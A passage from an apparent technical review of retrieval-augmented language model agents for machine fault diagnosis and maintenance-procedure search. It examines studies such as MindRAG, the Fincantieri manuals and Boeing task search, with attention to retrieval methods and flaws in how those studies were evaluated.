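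The order spectrum still includes vibration from sources other than the bearing. Löwenmark and colleagues' data lacked the bearing dimensions, so the search couldn't focus on the frequencies at which damage to each bearing part would appear. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) similarly distinguishes between giving a model a generic text summary of a spectrum and giving it one that includes those fault frequencies.

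A neural network can also learn a representation from data. Dimidov and Frank trained one to compress each 30-cycle window into 64 numbers, then gave three of Google's Gemini models a plot of the engine beside its closest matches. All three were more accurate when shown similar engines than when shown random ones. The best model had a typical error of 22.7 cycles, compared with 14.5 for a specialist model from earlier research. The smallest had an error of 43.1 cycles, slightly worse than always guessing the average life.

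### Similarity, filters and the number of matches

MindRAG and the automotive system both use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude, so (2, 1) and (20, 10) score a perfect 1. This helps when a mild fault has the same pattern as a severe one, but it discards much of the information about severity. In the paper mill example, a roller with a defect at low levels matched a cylinder about to need a new bearing. The match suggests what the fault is but not how soon someone must act. An agent that needs to judge severity should compare absolute vibration levels separately.

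Filters remove cases that would be misleading however similar they look. MindRAG combines filters and similarity measures in one formula:

score(d) = F₁ · F₂ · … · F_N × (w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Mφ_M)

Each filter F is 1 if the stored item d meets a condition and 0 if it doesn't, so one unmet condition sets the whole score to zero. Conditions can cover the machine section, sensor type, shaft speed and date. Each φ measures one kind of similarity, such as the similarity between two spectra or two positions in the plant, and w is its weight.

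Stricter filters exclude more irrelevant machines but leave fewer precedents. In all their tests, Löwenmark and colleagues kept data from motors and gearboxes in the same store as data from the rollers, although these components have little in common. They expect that separating the data would improve fault prediction. For rare components there may be no good setting, because limiting the search to the same type of machine could leave nothing to retrieve.

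MindRAG used ten matches when the software counted votes and five when a language model read the notes. Löwenmark and colleagues didn't test other numbers systematically. More examples can make a model worse. In a second simulation, Lee and colleagues had a filter become blocked repeatedly over 20 days, and after each cycle they added the correct labels for the latest data to the prompt. Most of the models became less accurate and kept predicting faults through a long stretch with none. One recovered during that stretch but then missed the next fault. The added examples were the most recent ones, not the most similar, so the result is stronger evidence about the risk of long prompts than about retrieval.

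### When nothing matches

Dimidov and Frank warn that when a type of failure is unfamiliar, top-K retrieval may mislead the model with partly similar engines, because it always returns K cases. Their system has no way to flag weak evidence.

MindRAG can select matches by a minimum score instead of returning a fixed number, but in its tests with a language model it always supplied five matches per recording. The instructions also required the agent to make a prediction when the recordings ran out. In one case the agent wrote that nothing was critical, then predicted a sensor problem because it had to predict something. An agent in a plant should be able to answer that it found no useful precedent.

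Choosing a minimum similarity score is difficult because shared noise can make unrelated recordings look alike. A builder could remove every case of one known fault, search with a recording of it, and note how high the wrong matches score. If they score as high as correct matches, no threshold will separate the two, and the builder needs a better representation of the recordings.

A search can also return nothing when relevant notes exist. When a user asked MindRAG whether one section of the mill needed lubrication, the agent searched the notes for "lubrication" and the Swedish word "smörjning" and found nothing. It then read all the notes for that section and found one that used a different form of the Swedish word and recorded 500 grams of added grease. If it had stopped after the first search, it would have reported that nobody had written about lubrication there.

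### Analysts' notes as labels

Almost none of the mill's recordings have labels, so MindRAG uses whatever notes analysts and maintenance staff wrote about the component. Each stored item pairs a recording with a note and gives the number of days between them.

A maintenance note can have opposite implications for recordings made before and after it. If a note records a new roller, a recording from ten days earlier probably contains signs of a fault, while one from ten days later should be healthy. If a note records a damaged cable, the fault is likely to remain until a later note records a repair. The symptoms of a bad cable or sensor come and go, so some recordings from the faulty period look normal. Other notes record routine replacements unrelated to the signal.

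Löwenmark and colleagues first tested the search without a language model. They used 120 notes and the recordings from 50 days before to 20 days after each note. They sorted the notes by keyword into five groups: replacements, cable or sensor faults, bearing faults, breakdowns and everything else. For each recording, the ten most similar recordings voted on the group, weighted by similarity, and a majority vote across the recordings decided the final answer.

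This method was right 82% of the time when the store included other recordings from the same machine component. Without those recordings, accuracy fell to 36%. The average across the five groups was 24%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Löwenmark and colleagues describe the predictions as essentially random.

The 82% is so high because the store contained the answer. For each query, the software removed only the recording being queried. Recordings from a few hours earlier stayed in, attached to the same note that the system was trying to predict. In a separate test, the search was also good at identifying which of 126 components a recording came from, with an F1 close to 0.8. A system can therefore find the right note by recognizing the component, without recognizing the fault.

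Excluding the whole component is stricter than real use requires, because an agent in service would have that machine's older notes and should use them. A realistic test would keep the earlier history and remove everything written after the recording, since the agent would not have those notes yet. Löwenmark and colleagues argue that the order of dates matters little while the production line stays the same, but this doesn't solve the problem of a note that describes the fault under test.

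Other researchers have separated test queries from the searchable past cases in different ways. Ouarrad and colleagues removed every window from the same recording as the query. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation* (2026) describes a test whose examples and questions came from the same runs, five seconds apart. The paper notes that this measures how well a model adapts within a run, not how well it handles a new one.

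### What the language model added

Löwenmark and colleagues then gave the retrieved notes to a language model agent, again with the component under test removed from the store. The agent received the recordings day by day, starting up to 50 days before the note. Each recording came with its five closest matches, their notes and the time gaps. The agent could ask for more data or stop early and raise an alarm. A second model compared the agent's written diagnosis with the real note.

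That model counted the agent as right in 92 cases and wrong in 38, an accuracy of 71%. Twenty of the 92 were only partly right, usually because the agent had named several possible faults. Counting those 20 as wrong lowers the accuracy to 72 out of 130, or 55%. The paper reports 65% because it leaves the 20 cases out entirely, which gives 72 out of 110.

The paper also reports 77 early alarms with 75% accuracy and 63 forced predictions with 67% accuracy, which add up to 140 cases instead of 130. The 63 should probably be 53, because the paper describes the 77 alarms as 59% of the total, which fits 130.

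It is tempting to compare 71% with the 36% from keyword voting and credit the language model with the difference. The model can certainly do things that keywords can't, such as recognize a negation or interpret a time gap. But the two tests differed in many other ways:

- The votes had to pick one of five groups, while the model could hedge and get credit for a partly correct answer.
- The model's store held only recordings from within ten days of a note, and the votes drew on a longer period.
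- The model could follow a component over several weeks before answering.
- Fixed categories determined whether a vote was right, but another language model judged the written diagnoses.
- The votes covered 120 notes and the model's test had 130 cases.

A fair comparison would test both methods on the same recordings and score them on the same five groups. It should also include a program that always answers "sensor or cable fault", the most common kind in the data. That answer would have been right in four of the ten cases that Löwenmark and colleagues print from this test.

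Removing the component under test left some copies of the answer in the store. Two of the ten cases have the same note, about a scheduled change of rolls on a particular date, attached to two similar components. When the software removes one component, the other stays in the store with the same note. Some component names also suggest that the two ends of a roller count as separate components, although vibration travels between them.

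An experienced analyst checked those ten cases against the original monitoring system. The agent had raised an alarm in four of them. It correctly reported a sensor fault in one and identified bearing faults in two others, eight days before the note in each case. According to one of these notes, the trend seems to have leveled off, so the analysts probably already knew about that fault. In the fourth case, the agent reported a sensor problem, but the note was about a bearing replacement. The agent also identified three sensor or cable faults without raising an alarm, and its confidence about a gearbox was too low for it to raise one in time.

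The remaining two cases were the scheduled roll changes. The grading model marked the agent wrong for failing to predict them, but the analyst considered its answer correct because the rolls had shown no bearing fault and the change was routine. The two disagreed on at least two of the ten cases, which makes the 71% less certain; it could be too high or too low. The analyst thought the agent would be a valuable addition to the existing system, especially when it explained the trend at each sensor.

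### False alarms after a repair

Löwenmark and colleagues tested how often the agent would raise an alarm on a healthy machine by running it on recordings that followed 20 notes about replacements. Most runs lasted 16 to 18 days, but the agent stopped early twice. They count one of these as a false alarm and say that in the other the agent correctly concluded that no alarm was necessary. But in the example they cite for the second case, the first one printed in the paper, the agent names sensors or cables as the main problem.

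One false alarm in 20 is 5%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 25%. Even at 5%, a machine with 126 components would produce about six false alarms every two and a half weeks. The 5% rate also isn't comparable with the estimate that fewer than 20% of existing alarms are informative, because it measures the share of healthy components that set off an alarm rather than the share of alarms that are useful.

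Some of the machines may not have been healthy. One of the printed notes is a request to replace a sensor at the next stop, so the repair hadn't happened yet. The grading also rewarded guessing what a note was about rather than diagnosing the machine. In another case, the note recorded a new sensor. The agent used data from up to 18 days after the note and concluded that it was probably about a faulty sensor that needed replacing. The grading model marked this as correct. It was a good guess about the note, but a technician who acted on it would have replaced a new sensor.

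### Matching a stage of an investigation

A fault can look quite different at the start and end of a case. A bearing case might begin with a faint signal, continue with extra grease that doesn't help, and end with a replacement. If the store has one embedding for the whole case, a technician who has just tried adding grease may not find that case.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Microsoft that divides each closed case into stages. A new stage begins whenever the understanding of the problem changes, for example when someone rules out a cause. The system embeds each stage and compares the present situation with all of them. It then returns the whole case, with the matching stage marked, so the agent can read what people tried next and how the case ended. A review step can also exclude cases that contain nothing useful, such as those in which the customer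 stopped replying.

The search was tested on 826 synthetic support cases about Windows Server, using queries from three points in each investigation. The table shows how often the results included a case with the same cause and solution as the query case.

| Share of the investigation in the query | Ordinary RAG | Search by stage |
|---|---|---|
| First report only | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| 30% | 71.9% | 87.1% |
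| 60% | 76.9% | 88.8% |

As expected, queries tended to match old cases at a similar stage. Queries based on the first report matched stages about 9% of the way through old cases on average, and those taken 60% of the way through a case matched stages about 54% of the way through. A smaller test on real software bug reports, with 30 groups of duplicates, gave similar gains.

The right case was found more often, but the evidence improved less. At the 60% point, the share of the correct explanation that the retrieved text supported rose only from 67.2% to 68.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether an agent then reached better diagnoses. Every test problem had a matching case in the store, so the results don't show what happens with a new fault.

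All this evidence comes from customer support for software, where engineers write down each step as they go. The idea should suit machines whose faults develop over weeks, but many work orders record only the final repair. The paper mill's notes are more promising because some components have several notes, from "keep watch" to "bearing replaced". Linking each component's notes in order would be a natural way to try the method.

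### Questions that need a database

Some questions require an exact lookup rather than a search for similar cases. If an operator asks which battery rack had the widest voltage spread during yesterday's alarms, the agent has to find the right table, select the right dates and do a calculation.

For such questions, the language model in the grid storage assistant from the previous section drafts a query, and fixed code checks it. This stops the model from querying a column it has made up or a table it has no permission to read.

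MindRAG has a similar safeguard for the names of machine sections. When a user asked about sensor faults in drying group 1, the checking tool found no section with that name and returned the full list of sections. The list showed that the group was divided into 1A and 1B, so the agent searched both. The Microsoft system also gives its agents read-only access to the original case records, so a bad query can't change them.

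None of these checks shows whether a valid query answers the question. A plan can use permitted fields and still cover the wrong week, or calculate an average when the operator needed a maximum. In one MindRAG session, the agent's stored instructions recommended looking for sensor faults in the peak vibration levels. The user then asked it to add a second method, based on variation in the sensor's voltage, and to check part of the machine. The query was valid and the calculation worked, but the agent ran only the second method.

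## Organising maintenance knowledge and finding the right procedure

An agent that has named a likely fault still has to find the procedure for that fault on that machine. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Mariani and colleagues, 2026) studies this search at the shipbuilder Fincantieri, where one ship system has more than 100 manuals, each with hundreds of procedures. Many procedures share the same symptoms. For example, two entries begin with the same sentence about missing vibration readings from a pump, but the cause listed in one is the signal cable, which the operator has to check, and the cause listed in the other is the sensor, which needs replacing.

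### Splitting text without losing the remedy

Search software splits a manual into passages and computes an embedding for each. A passage that covers several subjects matches none of them well, while a very short one may leave out what the reader needs. If the software cuts the text every 400 characters, it may separate a symptom, such as missing vibration readings, from the instruction to check the cable. A search for the symptom then finds a passage without the remedy, and the language model may make one up.

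*Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) compared four ways of splitting 60 Nigeria LNG documents into passages. A third were mostly text, a third mostly tables, and a third piping and instrumentation diagrams. People graded the passages that each method retrieved for 60 queries. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r across queries, where r is the position of the first relevant passage.

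| Where the software splits the text | Mean reciprocal rank | F1, top five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Every 512 characters, with overlap | 0.575 | 0.183 |
| At paragraph and line breaks | 0.589 | 0.184 |
| Where the topic seems to change | 0.557 | 0.167 |
| At headings | 0.644 | 0.152 |

Splitting documents at headings put a relevant passage nearest the top of the results but had the lowest F1, perhaps partly because of how F1 counts passages. A long section under one heading counts once, but the same text cut into three pieces can count three times, and a sentence that falls in two overlapping pieces can count twice. For someone looking for a procedure, the position of the first good passage matters more than F1. None of the methods worked well on the diagrams, which contain little running text.

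Software can also search short passages and then give the model the longer section around the best match. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) describes an assistant for the Rubin Observatory that works this way. In a troubleshooting table, the natural unit to retrieve is the whole row, which keeps the symptom, cause and remedy together.

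Page breaks cause the same problem as badly placed cuts. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, searched images of whole pages from the manual and parts catalog of a Lycoming aircraft engine. When they asked how to remove a cylinder, the system didn't return the full procedure, because it treats each page as self-contained and doesn't fetch the continuation. Fetching the following pages up to the next heading would be a simple fix.

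Some jobs require many sections of a manual. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, cite a study in which work on one connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 manual sections and 11 other documents. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) proposes grouping manual text by the problem it solves, regardless of where it appears, but leaves testing this idea to future work.

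### Tagging the equipment and the revision

Manuals for two variants of a pump, or two revisions of one manual, may differ only in a torque value, so their embeddings will be almost the same. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, show this with the documentation of PyTorch, a software library. They asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0, which doesn't have that setting. The search ranked the page for version 2.0 last of seven, because the pages for later versions all describe the setting and the version number in the question had little effect on the embedding.

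One solution is to tag every passage with its document and version, then exclude the wrong versions before comparing embeddings. MindRAG's filters for machine section and sensor type work the same way. In tests on software documentation and amended British laws, organising the store by version and filtering on it raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points. On the software questions, a plain tag filter was right 85.5% of the time and a more elaborate graph of versions was right 86.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

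The graph was more useful when it also stored the changes between versions. A technician might ask when a limit changed, and the answer may not be in any single revision. Software can compare consecutive revisions in advance and store each difference as a searchable fact.

The problem should be much the same for maintenance manuals, though Stuhlmann and colleagues didn't test them. In a plant, the harder part may be knowing which tag to ask for. A technician with a leaking pump is unlikely to type the revision number, so the agent should get the variant and the applicable revision from the plant's equipment register. Sorting by date isn't enough, because two product lines can receive updates on the same day and an older machine may still need its own manual. An agent that picks a superseded procedure may give dangerous advice even though it quotes a real document.

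### Combining keyword and embedding search

Embeddings also handle exact identifiers poorly. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) gives the example of a question about "Bridge-A Pier-3" in a store full of similar bridge drawings. The embeddings of the drawings lie close together, but a keyword search can find those exact names.

The usual keyword method is BM25. It scores a passage d for a query q by adding up a value for each query word t:

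BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L))

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage d, |d| is the passage's length, and L is the average passage length. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so a part number counts for more than "pump". The constant k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages.

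BM25 can't recognize synonyms, so builders often combine it with embeddings. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) gives the weighted sum, in which both scores are first rescaled to a common range:

score(d) = α · keyword(d) + β · embedding(d)

Suppose a technician searches for "replace shaft seal CP-410". The table shows three passages with invented scores. Each score is divided by the highest in its column, and the results are then combined with α = β = 0.5.

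| Passage | Embedding | BM25 | Rescaled embedding | Rescaled BM25 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal replacement, pump CP-401 | 0.90 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Seal renewal, pump CP-410 | 0.87 | 12 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Leaking pumps in general | 0.88 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The embedding search alone puts the right passage last, and the exact part number moves it to the top.

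This correction to the ranking depends on how the scores are scaled. Some software rescales them so that the lowest in each column becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With the same equal weights, the passage for the wrong pump then ranks first, by 0.65 to 0.50, because a gap of 0.03 between embedding scores now counts as much as the entire range of keyword scores.

Another approach, reciprocal rank fusion, avoids rescaling by using only each passage's rank. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes a drone safety assistant that gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) from each of two searches and adds the scores. This method ignores how much better the exact match was. The wrong pump again scores higher, 0.0325 to 0.0323, because it ranked first and second while the right pump ranked first and third.

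A filter is therefore safer than either formula when a query contains a part number from the plant's own list. For other queries, the builder has to find a good weight by experiment. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) reports testing 11 mixing weights on a separate set of questions. The best weight was 0.7 for one ranking model and 0.4 for another.

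### The Fincantieri experiment

Rossi and colleagues searched the ship manuals with embeddings alone. They randomly chose 25 sets of symptoms, each with a documented procedure, and wrote four questions for each set, 100 in all. Each question used either the manual's terms or more general synonyms, and either named the document containing the answer or did not. Naming the document is a big hint because there are more than 100 manuals.

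The researchers designed the system to run without online services such as ChatGPT to keep the manuals confidential, although they tested it on a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They tried six small language models on four questions and kept three: Llama, with 3 billion parameters, and Mistral and Qwen, with 7 billion each. The software split the manuals into blocks of 400, 800 or 1,000 characters and gave the model four blocks per question. With repetitions and different settings, the experiment produced 135,000 answers.

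| Wording of the question | Correct block first | Correct block in first four | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms | 34% | 41% | 5 of 25 |
| Looser terms | 10% | 19% | 7 of 25 |

Even with the manual's own wording, the search missed the right block in more than half of its attempts. Yet it found the block for 20 of the 25 symptom sets in at least some attempts. Repeating the same search on the same blocks should give nearly the same result, so much of this variation probably came from the block size. If so, splitting the manuals by entry might have helped a good deal.

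Rossi and colleagues then read the answers from Qwen, the best of the three models. The column for answers without extra steps is calculated by subtracting the share of complete answers that contained extra steps.

| Question | All steps | All steps and no extras | Some steps | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 64% | 36% | 28% | 8% |
| Looser terms, document named | 48% | 36% | 16% | 36% |
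| Manual's terms, no document | 44% | 24% | 20% | 36% |
| Looser terms, no document | 24% | 12% | 20% | 56% |

The 8% figure is the most encouraging, but it appears to represent two answers out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. It also applies to an operator who knows the correct terms and the right manual, and so needs the least help. Even in this case, only about a third of the answers contained all the documented steps and nothing else.

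The answers were better than expected from the search results. A retrieved block about a similar fault can contain some of the right steps, and the model also has general knowledge of machinery. When Rossi and colleagues emptied the store, 40% of the answers to the best-worded questions still contained some or all of the right steps. Such answers make a failed search even harder to notice.

### Procedures missing from the ship manuals

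Rossi and colleagues tested how the models would handle undocumented procedures by removing material from the store and asking the same questions. The table shows the share of Qwen's answers that were wrong.

| What the store contained | Manual's terms, document named | Looser terms, document named | Manual's terms, no document | Looser terms, no document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8% | 36% | 36% | 56% |
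| The symptom but not its remedy | 52% | 52% | 68% | 72% |
| Neither, but other procedures | 60% | 64% | 56% | 72% |
| Nothing | 60% | 64% | 56% | 72% |

Rossi and colleagues see promise in the answers that were at least partly right, and suggest that the model can adapt procedures written for other components. The last two rows give little support for this, since the error rates are the same with and without the other procedures. But some of the published percentages for the third row add up to more than 100%, so it may contain a copying error. The wrong answers typically reused an unsuitable procedure, merged several procedures into one, or gave only general advice.

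BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases two texts share, fell by only 9.7% on average across the models when the remedy was missing. Rossi and colleagues concluded that the model could still suggest the right procedure in the vast majority of cases. But when they read Qwen's answers themselves, they found that errors rose from 8% to 52% for the best-worded questions. An answer that names the right pump and repeats the symptom can share many words with the correct procedure and still recommend the wrong repair.

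They also had three other language models score the answers from 1 to 10. On a sample of 33, each model's scores had a correlation of between 0.34 and 0.48 with scores from two of the researchers. The best way of combining the three, which the text describes as the median, raised the correlation to 0.69. That is high enough for comparing large batches but too low for trusting an individual score. On the full set, looser wording did little to lower the models' scores, whereas the manual inspection found many more wrong answers. The researchers did that inspection themselves, without Fincantieri's operators.

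A stronger model would probably change some of these results. It could translate an operator's words into the manual's terms, search again after a poor result, or ask which of two pumps is leaking. The small models had trouble with questions that combine two conditions, such as one about a compressor that is switched off and displays "Oil", and a stronger model should handle these better too. Better general knowledge might reduce errors on undocumented procedures that follow common practice.

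However, replacing only the model that writes the answer would leave the 41% and 19% unchanged, because they measure the search that runs before it. Improving them requires better splitting, a better embedding model, keyword search or another round of searching. No model can supply a ship-specific step that nobody wrote down, and when a failed cable and a failed sensor produce identical symptoms, no model can distinguish them until somebody checks the cable.

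### When the answer must come from the approved manual

Aircraft technicians have to follow approved maintenance data, so a summary can't replace the manual. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a system for maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) in which the language model only ranks a list of task titles and never receives or writes a procedure.

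The software embeds each task's path through the manual, such as "Landing Gear → Brake System → Gear Brake → Removal". It leaves out the text of the procedure, which changes more often than the titles, so a new revision requires less re-indexing. For each query, an embedding search selects 50 tasks. The model receives their titles and identifiers and must return only a list of positions, such as 3, 15, 7. If the list isn't valid, the software keeps the original order. The technician chooses a task and reads it in the certified viewer, so the model can't invent a torque value, although it can still rank the wrong task first.

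Jo tested the search on 8,229 tasks from Boeing 737 manuals, with 49,643 queries written by GPT-4o. Many of the queries contained deliberate typing errors.

| Search method | Right task first | Right task in top five | Top five, maintenance manual, no typos | Top five, maintenance manual, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 46.8% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 63.4% |
| Embeddings | 60.7% | 85.3% | 90.6% | 78.8% |
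| Embeddings, then Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 79.2% | 91.6% | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Embeddings, then Qwen3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.6% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% |

The language model helped most with ranking the right task first. A small model did nearly as well as a large one at getting it into the top five, which would suit a company that wants to keep its search on its own computers. Typing errors in the queries caused much of the keyword method's poor result. On correctly typed queries, its top-five score was only three points behind that of embeddings for the maintenance manual, and slightly ahead for the separate manual on isolating faults. Jo didn't report results for keywords and embeddings combined.

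These scores are far higher than Fincantieri's, but the searches were easier because GPT-4o wrote each query from the title of the task to be found. The test measures whether a technician who knows which job to do can find its page, whereas an operator on a ship starts with symptoms and has to work out which job is needed.

Ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline then tried the system. They reworded official task titles in English and Korean and searched an English-only manual. The right task was among the top ten results in 179 of 197 searches (90.9%). The rate was 95.9% for English queries and 86.0% for Korean ones. Failures included abbreviated queries such as "l2 ceiling pnl remove", for a task titled "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". In the larger test, tasks with almost identical titles but different procedures were a recurring problem, because a search of titles alone can't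 tell them apart.

The average search took 18 seconds. Jo reports a 95% time saving for experienced technicians, who estimated that they normally need 6.35 minutes. The comparison favors the search tool because participants estimated their usual times themselves and the test used a mock viewer in a quiet setting. They also knew the official title they were looking for, so they could recognize the right result at once. On a real job, technicians would take longer to choose between similar tasks and might choose the wrong one.

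Ha and colleagues searched the Cessna 172 manual by comparing each query with images of the manual's 961 pages, which preserve the diagrams and tables. The right page was among the top five results for 93.4% of 400 queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the queries from the manual, and four specialists reviewed them. This approach should also handle differences in vocabulary better, such as when one manufacturer calls a part a "washer" and another calls it a "spacer".

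Their system then writes an answer from the five pages. The answers averaged 87.2% semantic similarity to the reference answers, but this isn't the share that were correct, since two answers that differ only in a torque value can be very similar. Where the rules require approved data, the system should return the retrieved pages as the result and use any generated text only to direct the technician to them.

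### Storing incidents as symptom, cause and fix

Records of past incidents can cover unusual failures that manuals leave out. In *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis*, Guan, Xu and Rogers (2026) tested a store of past incidents for Dataverse, software that universities use to publish research data. They call the method OM-RAG, where OM stands for "operational memory".

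The records come from 1,642 closed bug reports, selected from 2,283 because they contained enough discussion. A language model extracted a symptom, a root cause and a fix from each report and rated how clearly the report stated them. The search compares a new problem with the stored symptoms and causes, then gives the model the three closest records with an instruction to consider whether the old cause applies.

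The test compared this store with three alternatives on 1,172 reports. One used no retrieval, one searched ordinary passages from resolved bug reports, and one linked those reports to concepts from the official documentation. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1.

| Knowledge supplied | Correct diagnosis | Correct fix | Supported by the supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 0.184 | 0.429 |
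| Passages from old reports | 0.325 | 0.187 | 0.865 |
| Old reports linked to documentation | 0.526 | 0.373 | 0.684 |
| Symptom, cause and fix records | 0.931 | 0.809 | 0.965 |

Advice grounded in passages from old reports can still be wrong. The model mostly kept to the text it received, but that text often lacked the cause. Guan and colleagues attribute this to splitting the reports into passages, which can separate a symptom from its cause.

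The improvement may be overstated. The store of passages had only 1,147 items, fewer than the reports in the test, so it may have lacked information that the structured store had. The same automatic extraction also produced both the correct answers and the structured records, which gives those records an advantage in wording.

Guan and colleagues removed each report's own record before searching, yet 55% of the reports still had a match with a similarity of at least 0.90. That is surprisingly high, since developers usually fix a bug only once. The bug tracker may contain many duplicates, or some reports may have left a second record in the store, because the extraction sometimes produced several records per report. Removing every record from the same report and its known duplicates would show whether those records account for the close matches.

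The evidence comes from one software system whose developers discuss causes in writing. Even there, nearly 30% of the extracted reports weren't clear enough to use in the test. A plant whose work orders record only "bearing replaced" would have far less to extract. Asking technicians to record the cause and result when closing a job would probably help such a plant more than a better search method would.

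### Connecting failure tables from different production lines

New equipment has no incident history, but engineers have often prepared an FMEA table for it. Okazaki and colleagues combined 1,213 rows from 11 such datasets so that one production line could benefit from the analysis done for others.

Because the lines use different vocabularies, a language model breaks each entry into actions, states, components and parameters. "Chip placement" becomes the action "place" applied to the component "chip", and "chip misalignment" becomes a state of the same component. The resulting graph has 4,253 items and 9,341 links, and it connects entries from different lines through the concepts they share. A neural network trained on the graph then predicts which causes belong to a new failure.

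The ranking also takes the order of production steps into account. The method is meant to favor causes in the same step or shortly before it, and to penalize causes that come later:

total score = graph score + 0.6 · order score

The order score is 1 for the same step, 0.7ᵈ for a difference of d steps in the permitted direction, and −1 for the wrong order. A cause two steps earlier therefore gains about 0.29, and one in a later step loses 0.6. Tools that reason over a graph of the whole system, not just FMEA entries, can make more checks like this.

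Okazaki and colleagues tested the method on a line that assembles automotive pressure sensors. Two experienced operators listed 10 to 23 likely causes for each of three faults. The score, nDCG@20, is higher when correct causes appear near the top of a list of 20. The full method scored 0.719, compared with 0.450 for ordinary retrieval with a language model and 0.559 for a simpler graph network. Without the tables from other lines, its score fell to 0.610, which suggests that sharing the tables helped.

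Three faults are too few to rank the methods with much confidence. Ordinary retrieval beat the simpler graph network on one fault and lost to it on the other two. On average, just under half of the full method's 20 suggestions were on the experts' lists, and the method missed about four in ten of the experts' causes. For a misplaced chip, its top suggestion was a misaligned camera, although that step has no camera. An operator can use a list like this as a reminder of possible causes, but someone still has to compare them with the readings.

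### Lessons that the agent doesn't look up

Well-organized knowledge helps an agent only if the agent searches it. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) examined this problem at a test plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air. They built an ontology, a structured description of the plant's sensors, settings and connections, and attached lessons from the operators' journal to the relevant equipment. Software turned most of this into about 45,000 characters of text for the agent's prompt.

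The study tested four language models, with 9 billion to about 750 billion parameters, on nine tasks drawn from the plant's records. Each task had a tempting wrong conclusion, such as blaming a fault for a stop that the automatic controls had made. Adding the text to the sensor names and units raised the share of trials that avoided this conclusion from 60.5% to 80.2%, and the average task score from 0.566 to 0.777. When the agents had to search the plant's documents instead, the average score was 0.597, and they used the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials.

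Agents searched the journal even less often. In the four tasks based on real incidents, agents that could search it did so in 4 of 80 trials, and two of the models never did.

A separate experiment of 144 trials supplied the lesson from each incident in three ways. Bonus points allow some scores to exceed 1.

| Where the lesson was | Dehumidifier oscillation | Shutdown at low airflow | Dehumidifier stopping itself | Settings changed from outside |
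|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the ontology text | 0.885 | 1.019 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| In the prompt, as the journal record | 0.922 | 1.023 | 0.571 | 0.550 |
| Only in the searchable journal | 0.642 | 0.856 | 0.291 | 0.396 |

Putting the lesson in the prompt raised scores in all four tasks, and the original record worked at least as well as the edited version. In the oscillation task, the lesson included a recovery step, switching the unit from automatic to manual. Agents earned 100% of the points for that step when the lesson was in the ontology text and 41% when it was only in the journal.

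These results come from one plant, and retrieval is harder in practice than in the experiment, where Joo and Kim chose the relevant record in advance. An agent facing a new fault wouldn't know which record it needed. The plant's journal and documents already contain about 1.5 million characters, so somebody has to select from them. Joo and Kim prefer to add each lesson to the ontology when operators write it down.

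Another option is to have software always retrieve past incidents before the model starts its diagnosis, as in the battery agent. Joo and Kim didn't test this on their journal, and it would work only if the search found the right record. A more capable model may also search more readily. The largest of the four models was the only one that found the decisive passage in the journal by searching, and its score barely fell when the lesson was missing from the prompt.

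## Weighing retrieved evidence against a diagnostic model

After its searches, a diagnostic agent may have three conflicting assessments of the same machine. Suppose a vibration classifier labels a bearing healthy, four of the five most similar past recordings have notes about outer-ring damage, and the language model's output suggests a loose sensor. The designer has to decide in advance what determines the final diagnosis.

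The simplest arrangement, used by MindRAG, puts all the evidence into the prompt and has the language model make the diagnosis. In a second, a specialist model (a conventional classifier or physical model built for the task) makes the diagnosis and the language model explains it. The battery agent is close to this, because its neighbor vote is in effect a specialist prediction that the language model writes up. A third uses a separate rule to choose between the sources in each case.

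### Letting the language model decide

Donghwan Kim tested the simplest arrangement in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*. The study used three sets of bearing recordings, data from a semiconductor etching machine, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. It evaluated seven language models, but only three of them on the etching data.

Each model diagnosed every case three times. The first two prompts were identical and gave only the evidence. The third added one sentence with somebody else's diagnosis, which could be right or wrong. The first prompt was repeated because a model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, and such a change could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the added diagnosis.

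The main test used 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, with 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. Kim fixed the procedure before starting. The prompt summarized 52 process variables and compared them with normal operation. The advice came from a specialist model, a logistic regression trained on 300 other runs.

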